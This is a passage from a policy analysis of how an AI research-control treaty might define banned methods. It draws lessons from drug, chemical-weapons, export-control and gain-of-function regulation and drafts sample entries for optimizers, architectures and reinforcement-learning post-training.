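If the most valuable methods need ever more computation to show their value, a cap on computation prevents some of the discoveries a research list is meant to prevent. Forethought concludes that the case for banning research alongside a cap is weaker than the MIRI drafters thought. It also argues that a research ban would work badly if training runs kept growing, because with enough computation even a clumsy version of the transformer would beat an LSTM so easily that somebody would notice.

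The training contest gives a rough idea of progress at a fixed scale. Gundlach estimates that training a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 has become about 1.6 times as efficient each year since 2019, excluding gains from better data. At that rate, the computation needed for a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would fall below 10²² in almost ten years, or just over four at the threefold rate the drafters assumed. Ten years is still short for a treaty meant to last decades. Epoch AI also notes that models improved considerably over a year in which training computation hardly grew, which is difficult to explain by scale alone.

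Scale-dependence is a serious problem for effect-based entries, because officials would have to judge a method from small experiments. Suppose a treaty restricted any method with a compute-equivalent gain above 1.5. Sanderson and colleagues tested several methods on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Method | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
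| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The first two methods would be restricted or legal depending on which model the officials looked at. Sparse attention would be legal with either model, although its results were improving quickly with size and it is the method that Sanderson and colleagues expect to matter most in large models.

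### What hindsight hides

All of these scores overstate how many innovations the entries would have caught, because anyone choosing entries today already knows which fields turned out to matter. Only two of the 36 innovations are older than the transformer. A drafter in 2016 would have had no particular reason to list scaling laws, for example, because the subject hardly existed.

The catalogue also records what developers chose when every method was legal, and it includes some of the substitutes they could have used under a ban. GPipe, from 2018, splits a model's layers among chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. Two later methods in the catalogue do the same thing but leave the chips waiting less, so an entry that named only GPipe could have missed both. Nobody can list the substitutes that researchers would have invented if an entry had banned "pipeline parallelism" as a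 whole.

Finally, every item in the catalogue is a method that helped to build a leading model, so the test can measure an entry's recall but not its precision. An entry loses no points for also covering harmless statistics and engineering, as field-level words do, and even a ban on all computer programming would have scored 36 out of 36.

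## How have drug, weapons and software control lists dealt with substitutes?

No developer has yet had to work around a ban on a machine learning method, so the evidence on how well an entry works once people try to evade it comes from drug laws and from some controls on weapons, software and biology. Drafters in these fields have named single items, described whole families and banned outcomes, and in a few cases there are figures on what happened afterwards.

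### Synthetic cannabinoids

Synthetic cannabinoids are laboratory-made drugs, often sold as "Spice", that act on CB1, the brain receptor through which cannabis causes intoxication. Many are much stronger than cannabis. Chemists describe most of them as having four parts: a core, a tail, a head, and a linker between the core and the head. A maker can often change one part and keep the effect. Ten choices for each part would give 10,000 possible drugs.

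In 2010 laboratories reported 2,423 seized herbal products to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and 76 percent of them contained the compound JWH-018, according to *The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles*. Sellers labelled such products "not for human consumption" to avoid the federal law on drugs that resemble listed ones. In March 2011 the DEA banned five synthetic cannabinoids by name. Three of the five molecules are identical except for their tails. Makers soon turned to AM-2201, which is JWH-018 with a fluorine atom at the end of its tail.

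Britain had started with a family definition in 2009. It fixed the core and head of JWH-018 and let the tail be any of several kinds of carbon chain or ring, so one sentence covered all three of those American entries. Makers responded by changing the fixed parts. Parliament approved a second round of definitions in 2013, and Drug Science, a British research charity, writes that underground chemists "rapidly surmounted" both rounds.

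In November 2014 the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which advises the British government, proposed a much wider definition to cover a "third generation" of these drugs. The draft turned out to include zafirlukast, a licensed asthma medicine, and two opioids that were already illegal under their own names, so the ACMD exempted them. By July 2016 the council had published three rounds of corrections, which added two cores and exempted ten more compounds by name. The definition became law that December.

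### What happened to deaths

*Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, a study of 15 years of UK mortality data, gives the number of deaths linked to each synthetic cannabinoid and groups the drugs by the year China controlled them. China's controls matter because its factories supplied much of the world market. It added drugs to its list one at a time until July 2021, when it banned the whole class. The table adds up the study's figures, so deaths that involved several drugs may be counted more than once.

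| Synthetic cannabinoids | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled by China in 2015 | 18 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Controlled by China in 2018 | 41 | 54 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Controlled by China in 2021 | 1 | 5 | 50 | 81 | 100 | 10 |
| Other or unspecified | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 69 | 87 | 63 | 89 | 112 | 14 |

Most of the deaths in the second row were linked to 5F-ADB. Britain's definition had covered the drug since December 2016, but it was linked to 37 deaths in 2017 and 50 in 2018. After China listed it, the number fell to 5. Deaths linked to drugs that China had not yet listed rose from 5 to 50 in the same year, so the single-substance ban mostly shifted deaths to other drugs.

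A much larger fall, from 112 to 14, followed the class-wide ban. Patchy reporting probably doesn't explain it, since deaths linked to ordinary cannabis stayed level at 511 and 512. One year of data can't show whether the fall lasted, and some users may have moved to other kinds of drug. The fall is still the best evidence in any of these records that a family definition can do more than a list of names, at least when it applies where the product is made.

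China's definition of synthetic cannabinoids named seven cores. *Study of the Metabolic Profiles of "Indazole-3-Carboxamide" and "Isatin Acyl Hydrazone" (OXIZID)* describes how manufacturers switched to other cores, producing a new class called OXIZIDs that spread to the United States, China and Singapore. Other makers left off the molecule's tail. ADB-INACA, which was linked to one of the 2022 deaths, has no tail, so neither the Chinese nor the British definition covers it. A local laboratory can attach a tail after the shipment arrives, and *Tail-less precursors in synthetic cannabinoid production* examines a clandestine laboratory that worked with tail-less ingredients.

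Germany's definition, introduced in 2016 and amended in 2019, similarly led makers to try molecules with unusual tails. But new drugs have been appearing more slowly. *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid-type new psychoactive substance, CH-PIACA, in seized material* reports that only 11 synthetic cannabinoids were new to Europe in 2020, and attributes the broader decline in new drugs mainly to changes in the law, including class-wide definitions.

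### What the British definition cost researchers

Pharmaceutical companies keep large libraries of compounds, which they test for possible medicines. Companies told the ACMD that the number of controlled compounds in their libraries had risen between 8.5-fold and 150-fold after the 2016 definition took effect, as the council reports in *Considerations of barriers to research* (2021). Many of these compounds had no effect on CB1 but shared a structure with drugs that did.

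The government narrowed the definition in November 2019, almost three years after it became law. The change removed between 60 and 91 percent of the affected compounds, depending on the company. Even a 91 percent cut after a 150-fold rise would leave more than 13 times as many controlled compounds as before 2016.

Each building that held a controlled compound needed its own licence. Universities took about a year to get one, a third of the length of a typical research grant. Only one of the nine universities that answered the council had software to check whether a compound fell under the definition, so some researchers may have broken the law without knowing it. Some companies were moving the work to other countries.

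The ACMD considered exempting every compound that laboratory tests had shown to be inactive. This would have brought the definition closer to an effect-based entry, but the council decided the exemption would be too hard to write into law and too complicated to follow. It also rejected a return to naming drugs one by one, because the government would again have to add each new variant after it appeared. Instead it recommended letting research organisations hold up to 100 milligrams of a compound without a licence, which is enough for most early experiments. The risk of theft seemed low, although 2 milligrams of JWH-018 can noticeably affect a person.

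### Fentanyl and the drugs that followed

Fentanyl is a medical opioid roughly 50 times as strong as heroin, and small changes to it produce many other strong opioids. The United States temporarily banned the whole family in 2018, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. China's ban took effect on May 1, 2019.

Both definitions list changes to the fentanyl molecule. The Chinese one, which UNODC's *China* (2019) reproduces, covers any substance made by one or more of these changes, such as replacing one group of atoms (the propionyl group) with another of the same general type. The American definition, as the DEA gives it, is similar, and applies only to substances that have no entry of their own and are not approved as medicines.

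Neither definition requires the result to be dangerous, so a chemist could make a listed change, end up with a substance that has no effect, and still hold an illegal drug. In a 2021 review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, set out options that included removing barriers to research and making it easier to take a substance off the list if it proved to have no potential for abuse.

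Before the class-wide ban, American prosecutors often had to argue that a new variant was "substantially similar" to a listed drug. In a 1992 Colorado case, experts disagreed about whether a stimulant called AET resembled two listed hallucinogens, and the judge held that the law was too vague to apply to it. A family definition avoids this dispute because a chemist only has to check the variant against the list of changes.

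However, it does not cover other kinds of opioids. *Activation of μ-opioid receptors by MT-45 (1-cyclohexyl-4-(1,2-diphenylethyl)piperazine) and its fluorinated derivatives*, a pharmacology paper, warned soon after China's announcement that suppliers might switch to opioids outside the fentanyl family. Suppliers did later switch, including to nitazenes, which a Swiss company had developed in the 1950s. Nitazenes have a different chemical core and can be at least as strong as fentanyl. China added 46 psychoactive substances to its list in July 2024 and found new substitutes within a year. It then banned nitazenes as a class from July 2025, as Wang (2025) reports in *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances*.

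The bans on fentanyl's chemical relatives also did little about fentanyl itself, which had been a controlled drug for decades. The law against it was clear, but Mexican criminal groups still made the drug from Chinese ingredients because it was profitable. Annual US deaths from synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022.

| Type of entry | Example | How makers got around it | Main drawback |
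|---|---|---|---|
| Single substance | Five cannabinoids, US, 2011 | Changed a few atoms | The list is always behind |
| Chemical family | Seven cores, China, 2021 | Used a new core or left off the tail | Covers many harmless compounds |
| Similarity to a listed drug | US law on drug analogues | Changed the label | Experts disagree about similarity |

### Nerve agents and the Chemical Weapons Convention

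The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, combines a list with a general ban. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or uses as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The list, called the Annex on Chemicals, sorts certain chemicals into three schedules and determines what governments must declare and inspectors may check.

Many entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules cover families of chemicals. The entry that includes sarin describes a phosphorus atom with four things attached: an oxygen atom, a fluorine atom, one of four small carbon groups, and a carbon group of up to ten atoms joined through a second oxygen. There are 879 ways to arrange that last group without rings, so the entry covers at least 4 × 879 = 3,516 chemicals. Nobody has made most of them, but a weapons chemist who swaps one of these carbon groups for another still ends up with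 a chemical the entry covers.

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents starting in the 1970s. These have a nitrogen-based group on the phosphorus where the sarin entry requires carbon or oxygen, and no other entry covered them. The Russian whistleblower Vil Mirzayanov published their structures in 2008, but the schedules stayed the same for another decade.

In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. According to Chemistry World, the attack breached the Chemical Weapons Convention even though Novichoks were not yet listed, as did the use of chlorine, also unlisted, in Syria. Listing Novichoks gave inspectors the right to monitor who held them and who was acquiring the ingredients. Governments may keep small amounts of the most dangerous listed chemicals for purposes such as research, but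 must account for them down to the milligram.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) recommended this in January 2019, but one member state objected, so the question went to the full conference of members (OPCW, 2019). Russia proposed five groups of its own. The OPCW's technical staff did not think the fifth met the criteria for listing, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation urged Russia to drop it. On November 27, 2019, the conference adopted two sets of changes, the first in the annex's history. They took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

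Most of the new entries covered families of chemicals, but one covered a single chemical, a Novichok with a different nitrogen group. About ten weeks after the changes took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent that appears to have been a close relative of that chemical. No entry covered the agent, but the general ban did, so the gap affected monitoring but not the attack's legality.

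### "Intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and sensitive technologies should need an export licence. In 2013 its members added an entry on "intrusion software". France and Britain had proposed the controls because of human rights concerns, according to joint comments on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's website (2015). Companies had been selling repressive governments tools for spying on dissidents' phones and computers.

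The entry defined intrusion software by what it does. The software had to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and also take data, change data or make a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered equipment and software for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

People who defend computers do much of this too. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a phone made in South Korea. To prove that the flaw is real, she writes a short program that gets past the phone's protections and makes it run her instructions. She then explains to the manufacturer how the program works, which is knowledge a spyware company would also need.

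In May 2015 the US government proposed to adopt the controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* explains that, under the proposal, Americans would usually have needed a licence to share this sort of knowledge with a foreigner. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* describes a "deluge" of comments, including examples like the one above, where a licence requirement would stop a researcher from promptly warning a foreign company. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the wording both "overbroad" and "vague", and said the bureau's attempts to clarify it had fixed neither problem. The campaign group Privacy International asked for clearer wording in the Wassenaar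 list itself, and for controls based on who would use the technology and for what. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

The United States renegotiated the entry with the other members. In December 2017, four years after adopting it, the members exempted the exchange of information for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The American rule came out in October 2021, as Inside U.S. Trade reported in *BIS finalizes export control rule covering cybersecurity activities*, almost eight years after the original entry.

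A spyware company couldn't escape the entry by switching to a new technique, as it could with a list of names, because the new technique would still have to get past the phone's protections. But defensive work also gets past those protections, so an entry based on that result covered both, and the members had to add exemptions based on purpose.

### Gain-of-function research

Research on dangerous pathogens is the closest of these cases to a ban on AI research, because the government restricts experiments rather than products. In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus or bacterium a new or stronger property, often to learn how it might evolve. Some of these experiments could create a more dangerous pathogen.

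A 2012 US policy required special review of a federally funded project only if it involved both one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and one of seven listed kinds of experiment. A 2024 policy was to cover many more studies, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described it as narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024), of the New York Times, that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance.

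The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes. On May 5 President Trump signed an order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. That order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It covers work that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, including:

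- making an agent more harmful
- making it resistant to useful treatments
- helping it spread
- changing which species it can infect

The seven outcomes closely follow the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. The main change is that the order applies to any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease, rather than to a list of pathogens. It therefore covers a great deal of research that the 2012 policy did not.

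Tuberculosis was not on the list of 15. By July 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had suspended more than 40 research awards and flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended awards that concerned tuberculosis. Twelve of those fell under the clause on resistance to treatment. A standard way to learn how the bacterium survives antibiotics is to disable its genes one by one and see which versions survive better. This can produce a resistant bacterium even if the purpose is to find a drug that works. The group says that some of the suspended studies were meant to weaken the bacterium.

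NIH specialists had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, but the agency's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them. In a statement that OncoDaily republished in *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said it had asked staff to list every project that might fall under the definition, and that they had wrongly shortened the list by deciding for themselves which ones did. The scientific dispute was therefore also partly a dispute over who should apply the definition.

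The permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), replaced the 2024 policy in July 2026, and the U.S. government describes it as a shift from lists to risk. It keeps the seven outcomes but also covers research with a "substantial risk" of achieving one. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous research but allows funding for "potential" dangerous research if an independent board concludes that the project does not meet the definition of dangerous research. The board should normally decide within 90 days. Researchers who fail to report a problem can lose federal funding for up to five years.

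Under the policy, an experiment has the potential for an outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". A result that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. Reviewers can apply this test before the experiment, though experts may disagree about what is trivial.

Reactions to the policy were mixed. Lipsitch said it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Federal agencies had until mid-November 2026 to explain how they would apply the policy. That month, Harvard Medical School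 was still telling its researchers that the work NIH had flagged was paused until NIH set its own requirements. Some projects had by then been waiting for well over a year.

### What carries over to machine learning

A forensic chemist can determine the molecular structure of a seized powder and check it against the definition of a controlled drug family, whatever the seller calls the substance. A learning method can have several equally accurate descriptions. Mamba-2's central calculation, for example, is both a recurrence and a form of attention, and an inspector has no way to measure which description is the real one. Regulators defining a family of learning methods would have to specify which mathematical differences matter, which is harder than specifying which atoms may change.

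Machine learning researchers also have more substitutes to choose from than drug makers do. A synthetic cannabinoid has to fit the CB1 receptor, which rules out most molecules, yet makers still found new core structures. A developer who wants a lower loss can change the optimizer, the architecture or the training data, which share no common structure that a definition could specify. Developers would therefore probably get around a family definition faster than drug makers have.

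However, underground chemists may be a poor guide to how AI researchers would behave. Most frontier research happens at well-known companies with lawyers and a lot to lose. Pharmaceutical companies in Britain are a closer comparison, and the ACMD's report describes them applying for licences and moving work abroad, not disguising their compounds. A treaty that bound every major AI power would make moving abroad much less useful.

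The Chemical Weapons Convention separates what is illegal from what inspectors watch. Its ban depends on purpose, so poisoning Navalny was illegal even though the schedules did not cover the nerve agent used. An AI treaty could likewise ban any deliberate attempt to build superintelligence and use its list of methods to decide which projects to inspect. Purpose is less useful for ordinary research, though. People rarely have an innocent reason to put a nerve agent on a door handle, but a laboratory that wants cheaper training for medical models might write exactly the same optimizer as one that wants it for superintelligence.

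The tuberculosis suspensions are a more direct warning about effect-based entries. Whoever interprets a word like "dramatically" has a lot of power, and a cautious or politically motivated official can overrule the specialists. Asking experts before an experiment what they expect, as in the 2026 policy, would help, but predictions about training methods are often poor because the gain can change with model size.

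The exemption for small quantities is the part of drug law that would do the most damage if drafters copied it. Exempting a few milligrams of a synthetic cannabinoid in a locked laboratory does little harm, because the ban is not meant to prevent that. But in AI, a small experiment can produce the discovery the treaty is meant to prevent. An exemption for small projects would let much of the kind of work behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 continue.

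## Can an entry be drafted between the field and the single technique?

A drafter who finds "optimization methods" too broad and "second-order optimizers for transformers" too narrow has at least four other options. An entry can name a result, a mathematical property, a family of related methods, or a field limited to certain kinds of model. Nobody seems to have published worked-out versions of all four for machine learning, so the sample wording here is invented. Five cases make it possible to compare them:

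- Muon, the optimizer that evens out the patterns in a gradient
- a state-space hybrid, which is a language model that mixes attention with fixed-memory layers
- reinforcement learning on checked answers, as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero
- FlashAttention, which does the same mathematics as ordinary attention in less time
- an epidemiologist's new method for estimating how age, vaccination and other characteristics affect the levels of several antibodies at once

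A treaty that tries to freeze capabilities should cover the first three, and also FlashAttention if the drafters worry about hidden training runs. It should not cover the epidemiologist's work.

### Naming the result

An effect-based entry might read:

> Any method that cuts the FLOP needed to train a language model to a given pretraining loss by a factor of 1.5 or more, compared with the reference recipe in the annex.

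The recipe would fix a model design, an optimizer and a collection of text. To test a new method, an official would train models using this reference recipe with several amounts of compute and fit a curve to their losses. For example, the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for early transformers gives a loss of 3.77 at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Suppose the new method reaches 3.70 with the same compute. According to the curve, the reference recipe would need 1.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach that loss, so the compute-equivalent gain is 1.56 and the entry applies.

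Now suppose someone finds a better step size for the old recipe, which lowers its loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 3.77 to 3.73. The new method's gain then drops to about 1.2, so it becomes legal without having changed.

Differences like this have affected real comparisons. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that a 2 percent change in loss can mean a 40 percent change in estimated computation. They trained models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. When they adjusted the step size incorrectly as the models grew, the advantage quickly vanished. In the ten-optimizer comparison, reported in Ma (2025), *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the best gains fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion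 parameters. Moonshot's estimate for Muon was about 1.9 times. An official applying a threshold of 1.5 could therefore include or exclude Muon depending on which experiment they relied on.

Lowering the threshold to 1.1 would catch Muon in all three studies, but by Qiu and colleagues' rule the official would then have to detect a difference in loss of about half a percent. Stopping the test early could also give the wrong ranking, since Ma found that two optimizers can switch order late in training, as the step size shrinks.

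The hybrid is just as hard to classify. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the perplexities in Dao and Gu's small test correspond to losses of 2.16 for the transformer and 2.11 for the hybrid. If loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where *C* is the computation, the transformer would need about 1.6 times as much computation to match the hybrid. If the exponent is −0.1, it would need about 1.3 times as much.

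Developers would also have a reason to distort the results. Researchers who publish a new optimizer normally look better if the old one performs badly. Under this entry, they would want the old one to perform well and might tune their own method carelessly, so officials would have to run the tests themselves.

### Gains that change with scale

Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from a new method as a function of computation, f(C), instead of a single number. The new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to match the old method at C FLOP. An effect-based entry therefore has to state the amount of computation at which officials measure the gain.

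Ho and colleagues describe two ways a method can improve on the straight line they fitted to benchmark scores, in which capability equals k log F + b. A method that raises *b* lifts the whole line, and its gain is the same at every scale. A method that raises *k* makes the line steeper, so its gain grows with computation. For an invented example of the second kind, suppose a method raises *k* from 0.168 to 0.18 and the old and new lines cross at 10¹⁸ FLOP:

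| Computation used by the new method | Gain |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 0.85 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.4 |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.9 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.7 |

An official who tested this method at 10¹⁷ FLOP would think it harmful, and one who tested it at 10²⁰ FLOP would allow it, but at 10²² FLOP it is well over the limit.

Officials could test at several sizes and extrapolate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes how to divide a fixed budget among runs of different sizes to minimize the expected error at the target size. It recommends small experiments, used with care, for research on models but not yet for research on data. That is a serious gap if better data has contributed as much as Patel and Han estimate. The effect of better data is also hard to measure by loss, because a model's loss depends on which text the tester uses.

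The measured gain also depends on the choice of reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers with mixture-of-experts designs, each trained with more computation than the last. The gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

For a treaty, a fixed reference is probably better than one that officials update as methods improve. Suppose a laboratory makes three changes, each with a gain of 1.2, and the gains multiply. If officials compare each change with the recipe just before it, all three are legal, and so are any further changes of that size. With a fixed reference, the third change brings the total gain to 1.73 and the entry applies. This would stop small improvements from slowly accumulating, which the word "dramatically" allows. However, the entry would then have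 to cover whole recipes, since the third change is no more powerful than the first.

Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan makes this point in response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. A drafter could replace loss with test scores, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. But test scores are harder to extrapolate from small models than loss is.

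### Does a ban defined by outcome come too late?

Nobody can measure a method's gain until someone has invented the method. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 online essay by a corporate lawyer, makes a similar objection to broader proposed bans on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that if a law defines what it bans by the harm caused, it cannot apply until the harm has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

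The lawyer wants the law to ban measurable steps toward the harm. Nuclear agreements work this way, with thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI, the essay suggests, only as illustrations, capabilities such as a system copying itself without help or deceiving people systematically. The lawyer also expects companies to treat a loosely worded ban as they treat tax law, finding legal ways to do most of what it was meant to prevent.

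One of several readers who replied said that most proposals already define the ban by computation or chips. The lawyer conceded that the original claim was too broad and said it was aimed at campaigners, who often speak only of preventing extinction.

Another reader pointed out that a law can have a loose name and a precise text. The American "assault weapons" ban listed particular models and features, including magazines that hold more than ten rounds. A third reader thought this example showed the opposite danger, that a drafter can choose features that are easy to check but are the wrong ones. Many of the listed features concerned how a gun looked, so the law did not cover more powerful hunting rifles.

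Others preferred to start with an overly broad definition and narrow it as knowledge improves, because waiting for a precise one would use up the time left to act. One version would ban everything except a "Verifiably Incapable System", such as a model trained only on protein structures. A critic objected that the same logic would make a glass of tap water a nuclear weapon until somebody proved otherwise. A defender suggested simple exemptions, since nothing that weighs under a kilogram or follows a design from 1925 can be a nuclear weapon. But physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, and nobody knows the equivalent for AGI.

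A commenter who works in Tokyo suggested a different way to deal with companies that exploit loopholes. The commenter said that Japan's tax authority punishes companies for violating the spirit of the law even when they obey its text. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but does not let them rely on those answers in bad faith. An AI authority that enforced its rules this way could treat Muon as a second-order optimizer because it does the same job. The lawyer doubted that this would work in Europe, and in an American criminal case the rule of lenity would make it very difficult.

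The sample entry partly meets the lawyer's demand, because its threshold, a gain of 1.5, is a number and would apply long before any catastrophe. But an inspector can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb with it, whereas an inspector can measure the gain from a new optimizer only after its inventors know how to use it.

### Naming a mathematical property

A property-based entry avoids this delay because officials can check the mathematics before anyone runs the method. For optimizers, it might read:

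> Neural network training methods that multiply the gradient of a layer's parameter matrix, or an average of its past gradients, by another matrix on one or both sides.

Qiu and colleagues write the general form as

change in W ∝ −P⁻¹ G Q⁻¹

where *G* is the gradient and *P* and *Q* are matrices that depend on earlier training. (The symbols here are slightly simplified.) The entry would have to exclude the case where both matrices only multiply everything by the same number, because that is ordinary gradient descent.

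Shampoo and K-FAC both have this form. Muon does too, since its step can be written as

UVᵀ = (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M

where *M* is the running total of gradients. Muon's fast approximation also multiplies the gradients by a matrix, because one round of it is

X ← (3.4445 I − 4.7750 XXᵀ + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²) X

where *I* is the matrix that leaves others unchanged. The entry therefore covers Muon whether or not anyone considers it second-order. A drafter who had based the wording on Shampoo in 2018 would have covered Muon six years early. The property also seems to matter for performance, since all the fastest optimizers in Ma's comparison multiply gradients by matrices, though a drafter in 2018 could not have known that.

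The boundary between Shampoo and Adam is less clear. Shampoo needs a lot of computation for large matrices, so developers often cut each matrix into blocks and process them separately. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns makes 1,024 blocks of 128 by 128. Smaller blocks ignore more of the matrix structure, and Qiu and colleagues note that with blocks of 1 by 1, the original version of Shampoo becomes Adam. To allow Adam and forbid Shampoo, the drafter has to choose the block size at which the ban starts, and a company could avoid a ban that starts at 16 by 16 by using blocks of 15 by 15.

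The words "neural networks" do a lot of work in this entry. Suppose the epidemiologist puts the patients' characteristics in a table *X* and looks for a table of coefficients *B* that predicts their antibody levels. For ordinary least squares, Newton's method gives

B ← B − (XᵀX)⁻¹ G

which multiplies a gradient by a matrix, exactly as the entry describes. If the entry didn't mention neural networks, it would forbid new research using one of the most familiar calculations in statistics.

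Each property covers only one way of making progress. AdEMAMix falls outside this entry because it changes how the optimizer averages slopes and never multiplies by a matrix. The hybrid would need another entry, perhaps for "neural network layers that carry information from earlier text in a memory of fixed size". That entry would cover Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, as well as the older recurrent networks.

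### Defining a family

Drug laws often fix the core of a molecule and list the parts that may vary. A similar entry for post-training could begin with this core:

> Training a language model on language model outputs so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely relative to lower-scoring ones.

It would then list the variable parts:

- The scores may come from people, another model or a computer program.
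- The developer may compare each score with a predicted score, a group average, the score of one other output, or nothing.
- The developer may limit each update by clipping, by a penalty, or not at all.
- The outputs may come from the model in training or from another model.

The lists allow 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. These cover PPO with human feedback, DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, and DPO, which fits because it compares two outputs at a time. They also cover the simpler method of keeping only the correct answers and training on those, since this amounts to scoring each answer 1 or 0.

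The drafter still has to think of the right variable parts. Someone writing in 2022 might have listed people and reward models as sources of scores but forgotten computer programs, and the entry would then not have covered R1-Zero. Adding "or any other source" closes that gap. Leaving the core equally open would be riskier. Without the requirement that a language model wrote the outputs, for example, the entry would cover anyone who throws out badly written web pages before training, because that also amounts to scoring text 1 or 0.

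The core also has a gap. A developer can train a small model on everything a stronger model writes, good and bad, without scoring any output higher than another. The small model may still learn much of what the stronger one can do.

Like an entry for all post-training methods, an entry for a family of methods would cover safety training. It would define the family by how its methods work, and they work the same way whatever the developer wants the model to learn.

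### Narrowing a field by the kind of model

The fourth option keeps the field but limits the models to which it applies:

> New methods for designing or training neural networks, if researchers test them on a model that has more than 100 million parameters, was trained on general text, and has no single declared task.

This wording does not cover the epidemiologist's work, and it covers most work on large language models without naming any technique, but each of its three qualifiers has a weakness.

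A laboratory could easily stay under the size limit during development by doing its research on models with 99 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues study rules for carrying the best settings from small models to much larger ones without tuning them again. Such rules help developers save computation today, and under this entry they would also make the legal experiments more useful. Barnett thinks a strict limit on computation might push researchers toward methods that take less computation to develop.

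"General text" and "no single declared task" try to capture generality. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested six tests with the same aim in the online discussion of the MIRI treaty, and described them as bad ideas that might inspire better ones:

- Researchers must declare a specific task, such as driving a car, and "predicting text" is too broad.
- Nobody may search very rich spaces of possible algorithms, or make existing searches of that kind much stronger or faster.
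- Researchers must show, by removing parts of a system, that it depends on knowledge of its subject.
- A system is banned if other researchers can copy it into another domain and it works well.
- A system is banned if a team of testers can use it to do certain listed things.
- Researchers must explain why their work is promising, and the reasons must be specific to the domain.

The copying test is the most interesting of these because it is meant to measure generality directly. Muon would fail it, since it works on both photographs and text. The hybrid, reinforcement learning on checked answers and FlashAttention would probably fail too. But the epidemiologist's method might also fail, because good statistical methods usually work across subjects and this one might predict household spending just as well. The removal test could still exempt the method if it relies on facts about antibodies,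 such as how fast they decline after a vaccination. A method that improved regression in general would fail both tests.

The test's result also depends on whether retraining counts as copying. A network trained on chest X-rays is useless for satellite pictures until someone retrains it, but then it may work very well. The test bans most neural networks if it allows retraining, but if it doesn't, it may miss new training methods, which are valuable because they improve later models.

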